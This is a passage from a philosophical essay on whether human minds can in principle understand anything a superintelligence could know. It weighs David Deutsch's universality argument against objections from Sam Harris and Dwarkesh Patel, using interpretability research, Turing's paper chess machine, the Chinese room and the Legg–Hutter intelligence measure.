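| Writing | A picture for each word | Signs for sounds | Every word in the language |
| Numerals | New symbols for larger numbers | The value of a digit depends on its place | Every whole number |
| Computers | A machine for each job | One machine that reads programs | Every computation |
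| Minds | Inborn behaviour | Nobody knows | Every explanation, according to Deutsch |

If the comparison is right, it is not strange that a species with modest brains can understand anything that can be explained. Harris had found it suspicious that humans should have "just barely crossed the finish line into infinity", but in a jump to universality the first universal system gains the whole range at once. Later systems can only be faster or more convenient, so on this view an alien could not understand anything that humans are unable in principle to understand.

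Deutsch supports the comparison with evidence about human origins. In the abridged version of "Creative Blocks" (Oxford Martin School, 2012), he points out that humans can create explanations and apes cannot, although their DNA differs relatively little. He infers that the information for this ability must lie in those few differences, and that programmers may be only one idea away from an AGI. The small genetic difference fits a sudden jump, but it also fits a gradual change, because a few genes can make a brain larger or slow its development without giving it a new kind of ability.

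The comparison is weakest for explanations. In the other three cases, people can define the range without mentioning the system that covers it. Mathematicians can define the whole numbers and prove that ten digits are enough to write any of them. Turing defined his machines exactly before he proved that one machine can imitate them all. Nobody has defined the set of all explanations, or listed elementary mental operations that would be enough to produce them. Universal systems also usually have limits. For example, no finite string of digits gives the exact value of the square root of two.

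Deutsch was more tentative about this in the book than in his later statements. He called it a guess that every AI would be a person, or "general-purpose explainer". He allowed that there might be other levels of universality below that one, but said he had found no plausible argument for them, so he "tentatively" assumed that there are none. Rees's aliens would need a level above the human one, which Deutsch was not considering, but the same lack of a theory makes such levels hard to rule out.

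### Creating an explanation

A universal computer can run any program it is given. A person trying to understand something new often has no such program and has to come up with the explanation. So a critic can object that the ability to run any program does not imply the ability to come up with any explanation.

Deutsch agrees that these are different abilities. In the version of his essay published by the Oxford Martin School, he argued that creating new explanations is what makes something a person, and that nobody in 2012 could program this any better than Turing could have. In a line from the full essay, quoted in the discussion *Creative blocks*, he described what sets human brains apart as "qualitatively different from all other functionalities". He looks for the same ability in machines. At an event in Berlin in September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch whether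 he would be convinced by a future model that worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. Deutsch said he thought he would.

Deutsch answers this objection by arguing that humans already have the program and use it even when they learn from somebody else. Following Popper, he holds that nobody can transfer an idea directly into another person's head. His example is our distant ancestors learning to make fire. A learner who watches someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and put dry kindling in it has to guess what each action is for. Most first guesses are wrong, so the learner must be able to criticise them and think of others. Bayesian updating, which adjusts the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in, would not be enough, because it applies only to hypotheses the learner already has. If this is right, following an explanation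 takes the same creative ability as inventing one, and a being that could invent any explanation could also follow any.

However, this makes the alien's lesson harder, because the human pupil would have to guess what the alien meant, and could succeed only if the right idea lay within the range of human guesses. Deutsch writes that for an AGI "the whole space of ideas must be open", and that nobody could prove what such a program will never think, except by running it. But such a limit may exist even if nobody can prove it. For example, a program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes may run for ever, though nobody has proved that it will.

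### Better and worse explainers

Some people can explain far more than others, and many never grasp theories that others find easy. It seems possible for a mind to explain many things but not everything. If the ability to explain comes in degrees, humans might be somewhere in the middle of the scale.

Patel thought that even a cat might have a little of the ability. He described a cat that opens a door by climbing onto a countertop and jumping on the handle, without having seen any other cat do it. The cat seems to have formed a theory and tested it. Deutsch replied that genes can hold very sophisticated programs for dealing with new surroundings. A wolf chasing a rabbit runs through a pattern of trees it has never seen before, and another wolf in the same position would do much the same. He contrasted this with people around a campfire telling a frightening story about a wolf. A wolf can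 do things more complicated than anything in the story, but it cannot tell one, and Deutsch thinks that telling stories and forming explanations are the same kind of activity.

Deutsch's theory allows for differences among people just as it allows for fast and slow computers. Two people may both be able to understand a theory even if one takes much longer or they start from very different knowledge. Harris and Patel each tried to find a case that this answer could not explain.

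Harris imagined that a plague in 1850 had killed everyone with an IQ over 100, and that all the survivors' descendants had IQs of 100. There would be no internet, he said, and probably no concept of computation. Humanity would have been unable to understand a whole field of knowledge, including the theory that supposedly shows people can understand anything. Deutsch did not accept that the next generation would have no one with an IQ over 100, since that depends on culture. (Test designers also set the average score at 100, so about half of any new population would score above it once they had recalibrated the test.) Harris explained that he did not mean the biology to be plausible. He wanted Deutsch to imagine seven billion people, none of whom could begin to understand Turing. Deutsch replied that such a situation had really existed for almost all of human existence, because people's cultures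 had prevented them from using the capacity they had.

Harris asked about people who lacked the ability to understand, but Deutsch's answer was about people who had it but did not use it. Deutsch does accept that hardware could be too poor for understanding. Harris's example therefore shows that a population could fall below the threshold for understanding and be unable to tell what it was missing, but not that there is another threshold above us.

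The literacy figures behind Patel's question about quantum computing came from the National Adult Literacy Survey, and he said that people in its lowest level could not even total a bank deposit slip. The survey's report, *Adult Literacy in America* by Irwin Kirsch and colleagues (1993), put 21 to 23 per cent of adults in that level, but stated that many of them could total an entry on a deposit slip. It also found that a quarter of the group were immigrants who may just have been starting to learn English.

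Those details help Deutsch, who told Patel that a problem affecting so many people could not be one of hardware, except in cases such as brain damage. He compared it to learning Mandarin, which his friend Brett Hall would like to speak but never will. Nothing about Hall's brain prevents him, but he does not want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to flee to a very foreign country, and they quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. Deutsch said that someone who grows up thinking mainly in terms of pride, manliness and fear could study quantum computers, but would first have to learn much more than a language. Patel was not persuaded, and asked why people who could do better would so regularly choose lower pay and lower test scores. Deutsch answered that a culture builds its jobs around the skills of its educated members, and that people then mistake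 the result for a fact about brains.

Patel also said that the IQ scores of identical twins adopted at birth by different families have a correlation of 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. That is a little higher than in the best-known study, *Sources of Human Psychological Differences* (1990), in which Thomas Bouchard and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 on a standard IQ test and 0.78 on other measures of general ability. Deutsch suggested that separate families might treat the twins alike at a crucial age because of something about their appearance or behaviour that nobody has thought to measure. He did not name this trait, and a defender of genetic influence could fairly call the suggestion a bad explanation by Deutsch's own standards. But he was right that the hardware theory does not follow from the correlation. Bouchard and colleagues themselves warned against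 extending their results to severely deprived upbringings, since few of their twins had grown up in real poverty.

Even if genes account for most of the differences in IQ, the ability to explain things could still be all or nothing. An IQ test measures how many problems people can solve in a short time compared with others. It doesn't measure what a low scorer would understand after fifty years of good teaching, which the universality argument depends on. The findings on literacy and twins are therefore strong evidence against the idea that all people learn equally easily, but only weak evidence against Deutsch's claim about what they could learn eventually.

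### Who has to prove it

Deutsch's claim covers infinitely many explanations that nobody has tried to understand. A critic can fairly say that anyone who makes such a broad claim should have to prove it, and that doubters do not have to give an example of something people cannot think, which they could hardly do anyway.

Deutsch thinks a proposed limit on human understanding is worth taking seriously only if it comes with an argument for why it exists. When Patel asked what could falsify his view that all interesting problems are soluble, he answered that it is a philosophical theory and that no experiment could refute it. He defends it by arguing that each proposed limit is a bad explanation, because people say that some problem is beyond us without saying why. One could make the same kind of unsupported claim about anything, such as that a robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier and would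 recite prepared sentences for the next few minutes.

Mathematicians have such an argument for undecidable propositions. Deutsch accepts it but does not think it restricts understanding. If the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still write it as f(x) and study its properties, even though they could not work out its values. They would be unable to make some predictions but could still understand the law.

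This is a sensible rule for dismissing arbitrary limits, but Harris gave a reason for his. Evolution shaped human brains for survival in a particular environment, and Deutsch accepts that it left every other animal unable to create explanations. He therefore needs to explain why humans have no limits of their own. His explanation is the jump to universality, which he presented partly as a guess, so neither view should be accepted by default.

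### Limits that nobody would notice

If human minds could not form certain ideas, people could not list them, because they would only ever have had ideas that humans can form. Life would feel much the same to a species with permanent blind spots as to a species of universal explainers, so the feeling that everything can be understood is no evidence that it can.

A defender of Deutsch can reply that people would see signs of their blind spots. Explanations in one field often bear on others, and a theory that people could not form would probably be about something that affects what they can observe. They would then find measurements that none of their theories could explain. For example, in 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. No one could explain the difference properly until Einstein did in 1915 with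 general relativity.

Mercury also shows how little such traces reveal. Astronomers in 1900 could see that something was wrong, but they could not tell whether the explanation was beyond human minds or whether nobody had found it yet. Einstein's success settled that case, but even centuries of failure would not have shown which was true. A superintelligence that already had the explanation would allow a better test, because people could ask it to teach them. If it tried for generations and failed, that would be strong evidence of a limit on human understanding, although Deutsch could still say that the pupils or their culture lacked some necessary knowledge.

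### Explanatory Optimism

People who study neural networks already face a version of this problem. In mechanistic interpretability, they examine the computations inside a trained network to work out how it produces its answers. The network develops these computations during training, and they may involve concepts that no human has. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that the field depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, an unproved assumption close to Deutsch's.

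They define C_M as the set of concepts that a machine understands and C_H as the set that a human interpreter understands. If C_M lies inside C_H, the human can understand every concept the machine uses without help. Otherwise, some of the machine's concepts fall outside C_H, and these form the set C_M \ C_H. People may be able to learn many of them with effort, a good translation or a good explanation. Those that nobody can effectively translate into human terms are called alien concepts, and they form a smaller set, C_A, within C_M \ C_H. This distinction requires C_H to contain only what the human already understands or can understand without help. If C_H also contained everything a human could ever learn, every concept in C_M \ C_H would be alien.

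Suppose a network uses four concepts to judge X-ray images. A doctor already knows two of them, bone and shadow. After a month of study she learns a third, a faint texture that no textbook mentions. She and her colleagues fail to understand the fourth. It may be an alien concept, or they may not yet have found the right explanation, and no experiment so far can distinguish these possibilities.

The strong form of Explanatory Optimism holds that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence if its explanatory knowledge falls within "some explanatory complexity class", assuming they can use as much time as they need, memory devices, other tools and good explanations. The weak form claims this only for most of the important behaviour. Researchers might measure "most" by how much of the variation in a network's outputs they can explain. This measure could be misleading,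 since a network might use familiar concepts in 99 per cent of cases and an alien concept in the few where a mistake would be disastrous.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments that either form is true, but they explain why the question matters. If the weak form is false, interpretability researchers may need to find other work. If the strong form is true, people could learn anything machines discover.

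Ayonrinde and Jaburi also leave the explanatory complexity class undefined, though the meaning of the strong principle depends on it. Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by the time or memory needed to solve them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope for something similar for explanations, so that minds in the same class could understand one another just as universal computers can simulate one another. If the human class were defined as whatever humans can understand, the strong principle would be true by definition and would give no information about superintelligence. If the class included every explanation that any physical mind could have, the principle would be the same as Deutsch's claim and just as hard to prove. If the class were between these, a superintelligence might fall outside it, and then the principle would not apply. Deutsch's theory allows only one class of explainers,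 and he has not defined it either.

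## Running a program and understanding it

If people with enough paper are universal computers, they could carry out a superintelligence's program by hand, but they might not understand anything by doing so. Turing once ran a simple chess program on paper, and his notes on the game show how different running a program can be from understanding it.

### Turing's chess program

In 1948 Turing and his friend David Champernowne wrote rules for playing chess that no existing machine could run. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) describes how Turing took the machine's place with pencil and paper. Each piece had a value, from 1 for a pawn to 10 for a queen, and he added or subtracted points for features of the position, such as how many moves a knight could make. He had to follow up captures until no more were possible, then choose the move with the highest score.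 In 1952 he played a colleague, Alick Glennie, this way, taking at least a quarter of an hour over each move, and lost in 29 moves.

Choosing the first move takes only a little arithmetic. Suppose White is deciding whether to advance the pawn in front of the king by one square or two. The pawn earns 0.2 points for each square it advances, but moving it exposes the king. To measure the danger, the operator imagines a queen on the king's square, counts the squares it could move to, and subtracts the square root of that number from the score.

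| | One square | Two squares |
|---|---|---|
| Points for the pawn | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Squares open to the imaginary queen | 1 | 2 |
| Points lost for danger to the king | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Total | −0.8 | −1.0 |

Under the rules, moving the pawn one square scores 0.2 points higher than moving it two. Someone who had never seen a chessboard could calculate this without knowing what is good about the move. Turing moved the pawn two squares. Mathias Feist, who turned the rules into software for the company ChessBase, thinks that Turing knew as a chess player that the king was in no danger yet, and rejected the one-square move without calculating its score.

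Feist's software departs from Turing's recorded moves in ten places, so Turing did not follow every rule. Champernowne suspected that he and Turing had been "a bit slapdash". Turing also judged the moves by standards that were not in the rules. In his notes he called one capture "most inappropriate" from a positional point of view and wrote "Heads in the sand!" beside a later move.

He could do this because he knew chess, and he knew what each rule was for because he had helped write it. A person carrying out a superintelligence's program would have neither advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that someone running a chess program on paper need not know that it plays chess, since a string such as "N–QB7" might mean nothing to him.

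### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle based a famous argument on an operator of this kind. Researchers at Yale had written a program that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man stormed out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger was burnt. The program could answer that the man had not eaten the hamburger, although this was not stated in the story. Some people claimed that such programs literally understood the stories.

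In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing other symbols back. The people outside regard the batches as a story and some questions, and the symbols he hands back as answers. He becomes so good at following the rules that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know what the story is about. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because he could run any program and still understand nothing.

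Many critics answer with what Searle calls the systems reply. They hold that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle responds that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. Searle argues that the man would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

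In his response, Searle assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person does not. The philosopher Jack Copeland, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, denies this. Parts of the brain solve difficult equations when someone catches a cricket ball, though the catcher may be hopeless at mathematics. The philosopher David Cole imagines people asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers would not describe Searle, so any mind that understood them would be a different one, created by the running program. Roger Penrose finds it implausible that understanding could attach to a person's calculations without affecting that person's consciousness.

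Nobody has settled whether anything in the room understands Chinese, but the answer hardly matters to the dispute between Deutsch and Harris, because Searle and defenders of the systems reply agree that the man does not. If the rules were a superintelligence's program, the man would either be running a mind that understood things he did not, or be manipulating symbols that nobody understood. Universality would guarantee that he could carry out the simulation, given enough time and paper, but not that he would understand any of it.

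Adding more people to run the program would not help them understand it. In "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. In the same way, generations of clerks could together run a superintelligence without learning any physics from it.

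A few of Searle's critics argue that the man might understand Chinese after all, or that nobody should trust their intuitions about such a strange case. Nobody has experience of memorising such a large program, but these critics would have to explain how the man can understand the Chinese word for hamburger and still be unable to tell an English-speaking friend what it means.

Deutsch could also say that the person in his argument includes the paper, so the system that understands would be the person. This stretches the meaning of "person" a long way. Einstein was cleverer with his pencil because he could read what he had written and go on thinking with it. The clerk's notes are only marks to him, and he could not use them to decide anything for himself.

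The clerk might still benefit from running the program. If it could converse in English, he could write a question on the tape and, after an immense amount of copying, read the answer. But he would then be in the same position as the people the alien comes to teach in Harris's example, and running the program would not show whether he or they could understand what they were taught.

### What the clerk lacks

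In an online discussion of *The Beginning of Infinity*, one reader used himself as a young child as a test case. In kindergarten he knew some arithmetic and could have learned the steps of Boolean logic, in which every value is either true or false. Engineers can build any computation out of such steps, so he could have performed any operation that a computer performs. But he would not have known why he was performing these operations or how they related to anything else. If he had forgotten a step, he could not have worked it out again, and he might not have noticed that it was missing.

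Suppose a teacher gives the child two cards, each black or white, and two empty squares to fill in. He colours the left square black if both cards are black, and the right square black if exactly one of them is. If black stands for 1 and white for 0, he is adding binary numbers, though as far as he knows he is only colouring squares. Two black cards, for example, give 10, which is two in binary.

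Philosophers of science have proposed several accounts of what is missing in cases like this. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, starts from the view that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it. He argues that a person can know an explanation without grasping it, and gives an example from biology. Biologists often use models in which any animal in a group is equally likely to mate with any other. Real animals tend to mate with their neighbours, which makes inbreeding more common than such a model predicts. Biologists correct for this by entering a smaller population than the real one, called the effective population. A student in Strevens's example has memorised the formulas for this number and applies them "accurately but blindly", without knowing why the effective population has to differ from the real one.

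Strevens thinks that grasping a concept means being able to recognise instances of it. The child can recognise a black card but not a sum. The student at least knows that the formulas are about animals, but the clerk can't even tell which of his marks stand for a concept, let alone recognise an instance of it in the world.

The clerk has a stronger claim to understanding if understanding is a kind of compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take up the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's proposal that people understand a set of observations if they have a shorter account from which they could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. For example, a formula and a starting position can replace an endless list of a pendulum's positions. If the superintelligence's program contains a compact theory of physics, the clerk can reproduce the data by running it. The child can likewise produce every sum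 of two binary digits from his two rules.

But a computer can also reproduce a document from a zip file, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that a zip file generally gives anyone more understanding than the original, so they count only compressions that help people understand. This criterion excludes the zip file, and presumably the clerk, but it doesn't define understanding.

Other philosophers define understanding by what a person can do with an idea. Henk de Regt calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding*). Someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed tin will raise the pressure inside, because faster molecules hit the walls harder. Stephen Grimm and Soazig Le Bihan, whose views Strevens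 also surveys, connect understanding with the ability to reason about possibilities, which would let a person say what would happen if something were different.

The clerk can only do exact calculations. To find out what would happen if gravity were twice as strong, he would have to change the right symbols and run the program again, but he does not know which symbols those are. Similarly, the child would be stuck if the teacher added a third card. A child who knew that the game was addition could work out the new rules: colour the left square if two or more cards are black, and the right square if one or three are.

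De Regt offers his test as a sufficient condition, so someone who fails it might still understand the theory in some other way. But the clerk and the child also fail Strevens's test, and they pass the compression test only in the sense that a computer does. Neither would count as understanding the computation under any of these accounts, unless the standard is low enough that unzipping a file also counts as understanding.

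### Learning the idea without copying the steps

Deutsch can accept all this and reply that he never had a clerk in mind. In his view, people acquire knowledge by guessing and criticism, without needing to imitate the teacher's brain. People learn chess without simulating Kasparov's neurons, and a person could likewise learn a superintelligence's physics without copying out its program. They could learn the theory at a level of abstraction that suits a human mind, leaving out details that don't affect the explanation.

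In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch uses an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Someone arranges a huge network of dominoes so that their falling tests whether a number is prime, and sets it to test 641. One domino never falls. The fact that 641 is prime explains this much better than a list of every collision in the network would, though the list would be accurate. A person who knows that fact and how the network works understands why the domino is still standing without following any of the collisions.

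The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can describe a machine that processes information. They fit Turing's chess program well.

| Marr's level | What it describes | Turing's program |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | The goal, and why the method suits it | Find a good move by estimating which positions favour White |
| Algorithmic | The steps, and what the symbols represent | Follow up captures, add the points and pick the highest score |
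| Implementation | The physical process | Pencil marks on paper, or signals in a chip |

A complete description at one level does not always provide one at another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers already know essentially everything about neural networks at the level of implementation. They can read every number in a network, change any of them and repeat an experiment exactly, but they still do not understand how most networks produce their answers. In this respect they resemble the clerk. They are looking for an account at the higher levels.

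Such an account may be hard to extract. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that it may be difficult, or even impossible, to turn low-level explanations into higher-level ones, though they think the problem can be overcome. They compare it to deriving the laws of thermodynamics from particle physics, which nobody knows how to do in general. But the comparison also supports Deutsch's view, because people can find the right level of explanation without deriving it from a lower one. Engineers and physicists worked out much of thermodynamics by studying heat and steam engines, before scientists agreed that atoms existed.

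Deutsch's reply therefore has to assume that every explanation has a version at some level that a human mind can understand. He can support this by pointing out that explanations depend on patterns. If a process had no pattern, the superintelligence could only calculate each step and would have no explanation that people lacked.

That covers processes that nobody could explain, but not a pattern that shortens a billion pages of data to a million pages of theory. A superintelligence might take in those million pages as a single thought. People could study them chapter by chapter, but they might understand every chapter without seeing why the whole theory works.

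A simpler version of a superintelligence's theory might fit in a human mind by leaving out something important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation for a particular person depends on the concepts that person already has and on how precise the explanation needs to be for its purpose. Most chess players would be content to hear that Turing's program wins pieces when it can and otherwise keeps its own pieces active. That is roughly right, but it doesn't explain why the program should open by moving a pawn one square instead of two. To understand that, a player has to look at the arithmetic, which is easy enough to follow. For a superintelligence's theory, the only explanations available might be a rough summary and a calculation too long for any human to follow.

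The child in the online discussion grew up, which is encouraging for Deutsch. The man thought he would have had no hope in kindergarten of understanding how group theory, a branch of algebra, applies to semiconductors, but that by early high school he could probably have followed an explanation with some extra effort. Millions of people have learned ideas that once meant nothing to them because someone found a way to explain them at a level they could follow. But someone had already understood each of those ideas, so the success of schools is weak evidence about ideas no human has ever had.

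## Whether greater intelligence differs in degree or in kind

A superintelligence might be ahead of people as a teenager is ahead of a small child, or as people are ahead of chimpanzees. A child who cannot follow an explanation of semiconductors may follow it ten years later, but a chimpanzee will not, however long anyone teaches it. Deutsch and Harris disagreed about this more than is apparent from their conversation.

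Deutsch's theory has a sharp break between animals and universal explainers and no further break above people, though he did not correct Harris for summing up his argument in terms of a continuum of intelligence. He allows a continuum only among people, including machines that think. He told Harris that even IQ is "just knowledge of a certain type".

### Three pictures of intelligence

The disagreement is about how many thresholds lie between the simplest minds and the most capable ones possible.

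| Picture | Chimpanzees and people | People and a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth scale | People have more of the same abilities | The superintelligence has more still |
| One threshold | Only people can explain things | Both can explain everything, though not equally fast |
| Several thresholds | People have passed a threshold that chimpanzees have not | The superintelligence may have passed another |

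Harris's fear does not require a threshold above human intelligence, only a large enough difference in degree. If chimpanzees differ from people only in degree, then a difference in degree is enough to keep every chimpanzee from learning quantum theory. A superintelligence equally far ahead of people could have ideas that people could not be taught. A smooth scale of intelligence therefore does not settle the question in Deutsch's favor, even though it contains no barrier.

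The size of the gap between people and a superintelligence matters much less if there is a single threshold and people are past it. Deutsch believes this because of the jump to universality, in which a system gains its whole range at once. If there are several thresholds, as Rees's aliens would require, extra time and paper would help people past the next one only if a lack of time and paper had held them back.

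Differences in degree can produce differences in kind. Water on a stove gets steadily hotter, and at 100°C it boils. A steady increase in some capacity of the brain might likewise give an animal an ability its ancestors did not have at all. Evidence that brains evolved gradually is therefore not evidence against new abilities appearing at a threshold.

### Faster, larger and better minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in the third chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", a definition quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".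 *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, compares these to three ways a baker could be better, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

Deutsch's theory allows for machines like those Harris imagined, which think a million times faster than people and so get through nearly 20,000 years of thought in a week. It also allows for large groups of such machines. A group is most useful when its members can divide up the work. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, someone ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

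Bostrom explains quality, the disputed form, by comparing people with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. In the reading group's discussion, one participant suggested an ability that nobody has yet, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex". This would be a part of the mind specialised for computer code, as parts of the human brain are for vision. A programmer who had one might notice a bug as easily as most people notice that a chair is upside down.

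The group also asked whether differences in quality are only differences in speed, since a person can in principle work through any computation by hand. Suppose two clerks must check a million raffle tickets for duplicate numbers. One compares every ticket with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. The other sorts the tickets first and then compares neighbours, which takes about 21 million. To finish at the same time, the first clerk would have to work about 24,000 times as fast. With ten million tickets, he would need to be about 200,000 times as fast, so no fixed increase in speed is equivalent to the better method.

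A clerk with a better sorting method could explain it in a sentence, and a slower clerk would then be as good as she is. Deutsch thinks all differences in quality work this way. But her explanation relies on the slower clerk already knowing what it means for one number to be larger than another. It is harder to see how anyone could use words to pass on a codic cortex, a hypothetical brain area specialized for perceiving code.

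Speed also does little for someone who has no method for using it. A participant in the same discussion imagined giving a monkey an immensely fast universal computer. The monkey might know that it wanted unlimited bananas, but it would not know how to use the computer to get them.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further than Bostrom. In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), he argues that a truly general machine could take all three forms, so AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. He also argues that people are not general in this sense, because one person can learn only a few fields and people cannot easily copy skills from one another. He adds that computers can run any algorithm a person uses, but people cannot run some of the algorithms computers use. This is true in practice, but in principle Turing's clerk could run them all, perhaps without understanding any of them.

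### Building a mind without understanding it

Bostrom calls the tasks that a system can do by itself its direct reach. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, because speed helps most with some tasks and numbers or quality with others. A system's indirect reach also includes whatever it could achieve by first building a more suitable system. Bostrom thinks all three forms have the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time create the others. Humans also have this indirect reach if they can build at least one of the three.

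This is much weaker than Deutsch's conclusion, though it sounds similar. A builder's indirect reach includes everything that the finished product can do. By this standard, two parents who cannot read music have symphonies within their indirect reach if their daughter might become a composer. Quantum theory is likewise within the indirect reach of natural selection, which has no understanding but produced the brains that worked the theory out.

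Human engineers are not blind in that way, and Deutsch expects them to need a theory of how minds create explanations before they can build an AGI. But knowing how a mind works does not mean knowing everything it will think of. Turing knew how his universal machine worked, yet he proved that no general method could predict what every one of its programs would do.

The difficulty grows if machines build other machines. Suppose people build a machine that designs a second one, which designs a third, and the third discovers a new physics. The discovery was within people's indirect reach from the start, but somebody or something would still have to explain it to them before they could understand it.

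### One number for every mind

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, tried to put all minds on a single scale. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program. An environment is anything it interacts with, such as a game or a maze, that sends back observations and rewards. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent, written π, is:

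Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is one environment, and the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An agent's intelligence is the weighted sum of its expected rewards in all these environments, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

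Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank several agents. An agent that acts at random scores very low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores low, because it can only play chess. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards should score higher, and programs that remember more or plan ahead should do better than that. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected reward, taking every possible environment into account, scores highest. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so every real superintelligence would score below it.

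In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a small difference in degree determines whether an agent has an ability at all. In each round of a game, the agent chooses up or down, and it earns a reward only if its choice differs from its previous one. The simple program cannot learn to alternate, however long it plays, because its table does not record its previous move. A program that remembers one move further back can learn to alternate, yet it scores only somewhat higher on Legg and Hutter's scale.

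A single number can also hide such differences completely. The table compares two invented agents in two environments, one with a complexity of 2 bits and the other with a complexity of 4 bits.

| | Reward in the simpler environment (weight 1/4) | Reward in the more complex one (weight 1/16) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The totals are equal, though Agent A can do nothing in the more complex environment. Any single environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of less than 1 in 10^30. If a superintelligence had one profound theory that people could never grasp, and the theory was useful only in one such environment, their scores would hardly differ because of it.

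The formula also rewards speed, which is not part of Deutsch's claim. In the alternating game, the reward halves every round, so an agent that takes ten rounds to discover the trick has missed all but a thousandth of the possible reward. Legg and Hutter designed it this way because an agent might eventually solve a hard problem just by trying a vast number of solutions, which would not take much intelligence. People could therefore score far below a superintelligence even if Deutsch is right that they would eventually understand everything.

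Nobody can say how people would score, because no program can compute K in every case. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not do especially well against some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory information. Yampolskiy went further in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), writing that AI was arguably already smarter than any human if intelligence is average performance across all possible problems. A definition that gives this result for the AI of 2020 probably describes something other than what Deutsch and Harris were arguing about.

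Critics have also attacked the weights. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this as a basis for defining intelligence. Changing the weights could change how the same agents rank.

Kelly (2017), a writer on technology, objects to ranking minds along a single line. He compares them to symphonies, which differ in pitch, melody and tempo as well as loudness. He describes intelligence as a space with many dimensions, in which some minds are complex and others are simple but extreme in one respect. His view makes it less clear what it would mean for a superintelligence to be above people, but it doesn't guarantee that people could understand one. A mind far away in an unfamiliar direction might be harder to understand than one further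 along a familiar line.

### People and other apes

Charles Darwin thought that the minds of humans and other animals differ in degree and not in kind. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* supports this view by tracing the foundations of human intelligence back to microbes, which can sense changes in their surroundings and coordinate their responses. But this shows only that human minds had simple origins. Chimpanzees provide a better test of Darwin's view because they are among our closest living relatives and researchers can give them the same tasks as people.

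The psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli (2008) argued in *Darwin's Mistake* that human and animal minds differ in kind. They reviewed experiments on many abilities, including comparing relations. In one test, an animal sees a pair of pictures, such as two apples, and has to choose between two shoes and a cup with a key. The two shoes are the right answer because they match each other, as the apples do. Some chimpanzees and baboons have passed tests of this kind.

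Penn and colleagues think the animals may have passed without any idea of sameness, by matching the amount of variety in each display, measured as entropy. Two identical pictures have an entropy of 0 bits and two different ones have 1 bit, so an animal that picks the display with the same entropy as the sample is always right. With 16 pictures in each display, the difference grows from 1 bit to 4. This explanation predicts that animals will do better with larger displays, as Joël Fagot and colleagues had found with baboons in 2001.

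Penn and colleagues concluded that animals notice how things look and where they are, but that only people reason about the roles things play. For example, a person can see that a fuse protects a circuit the way a safety valve protects a boiler, though the fuse and the valve look nothing alike.

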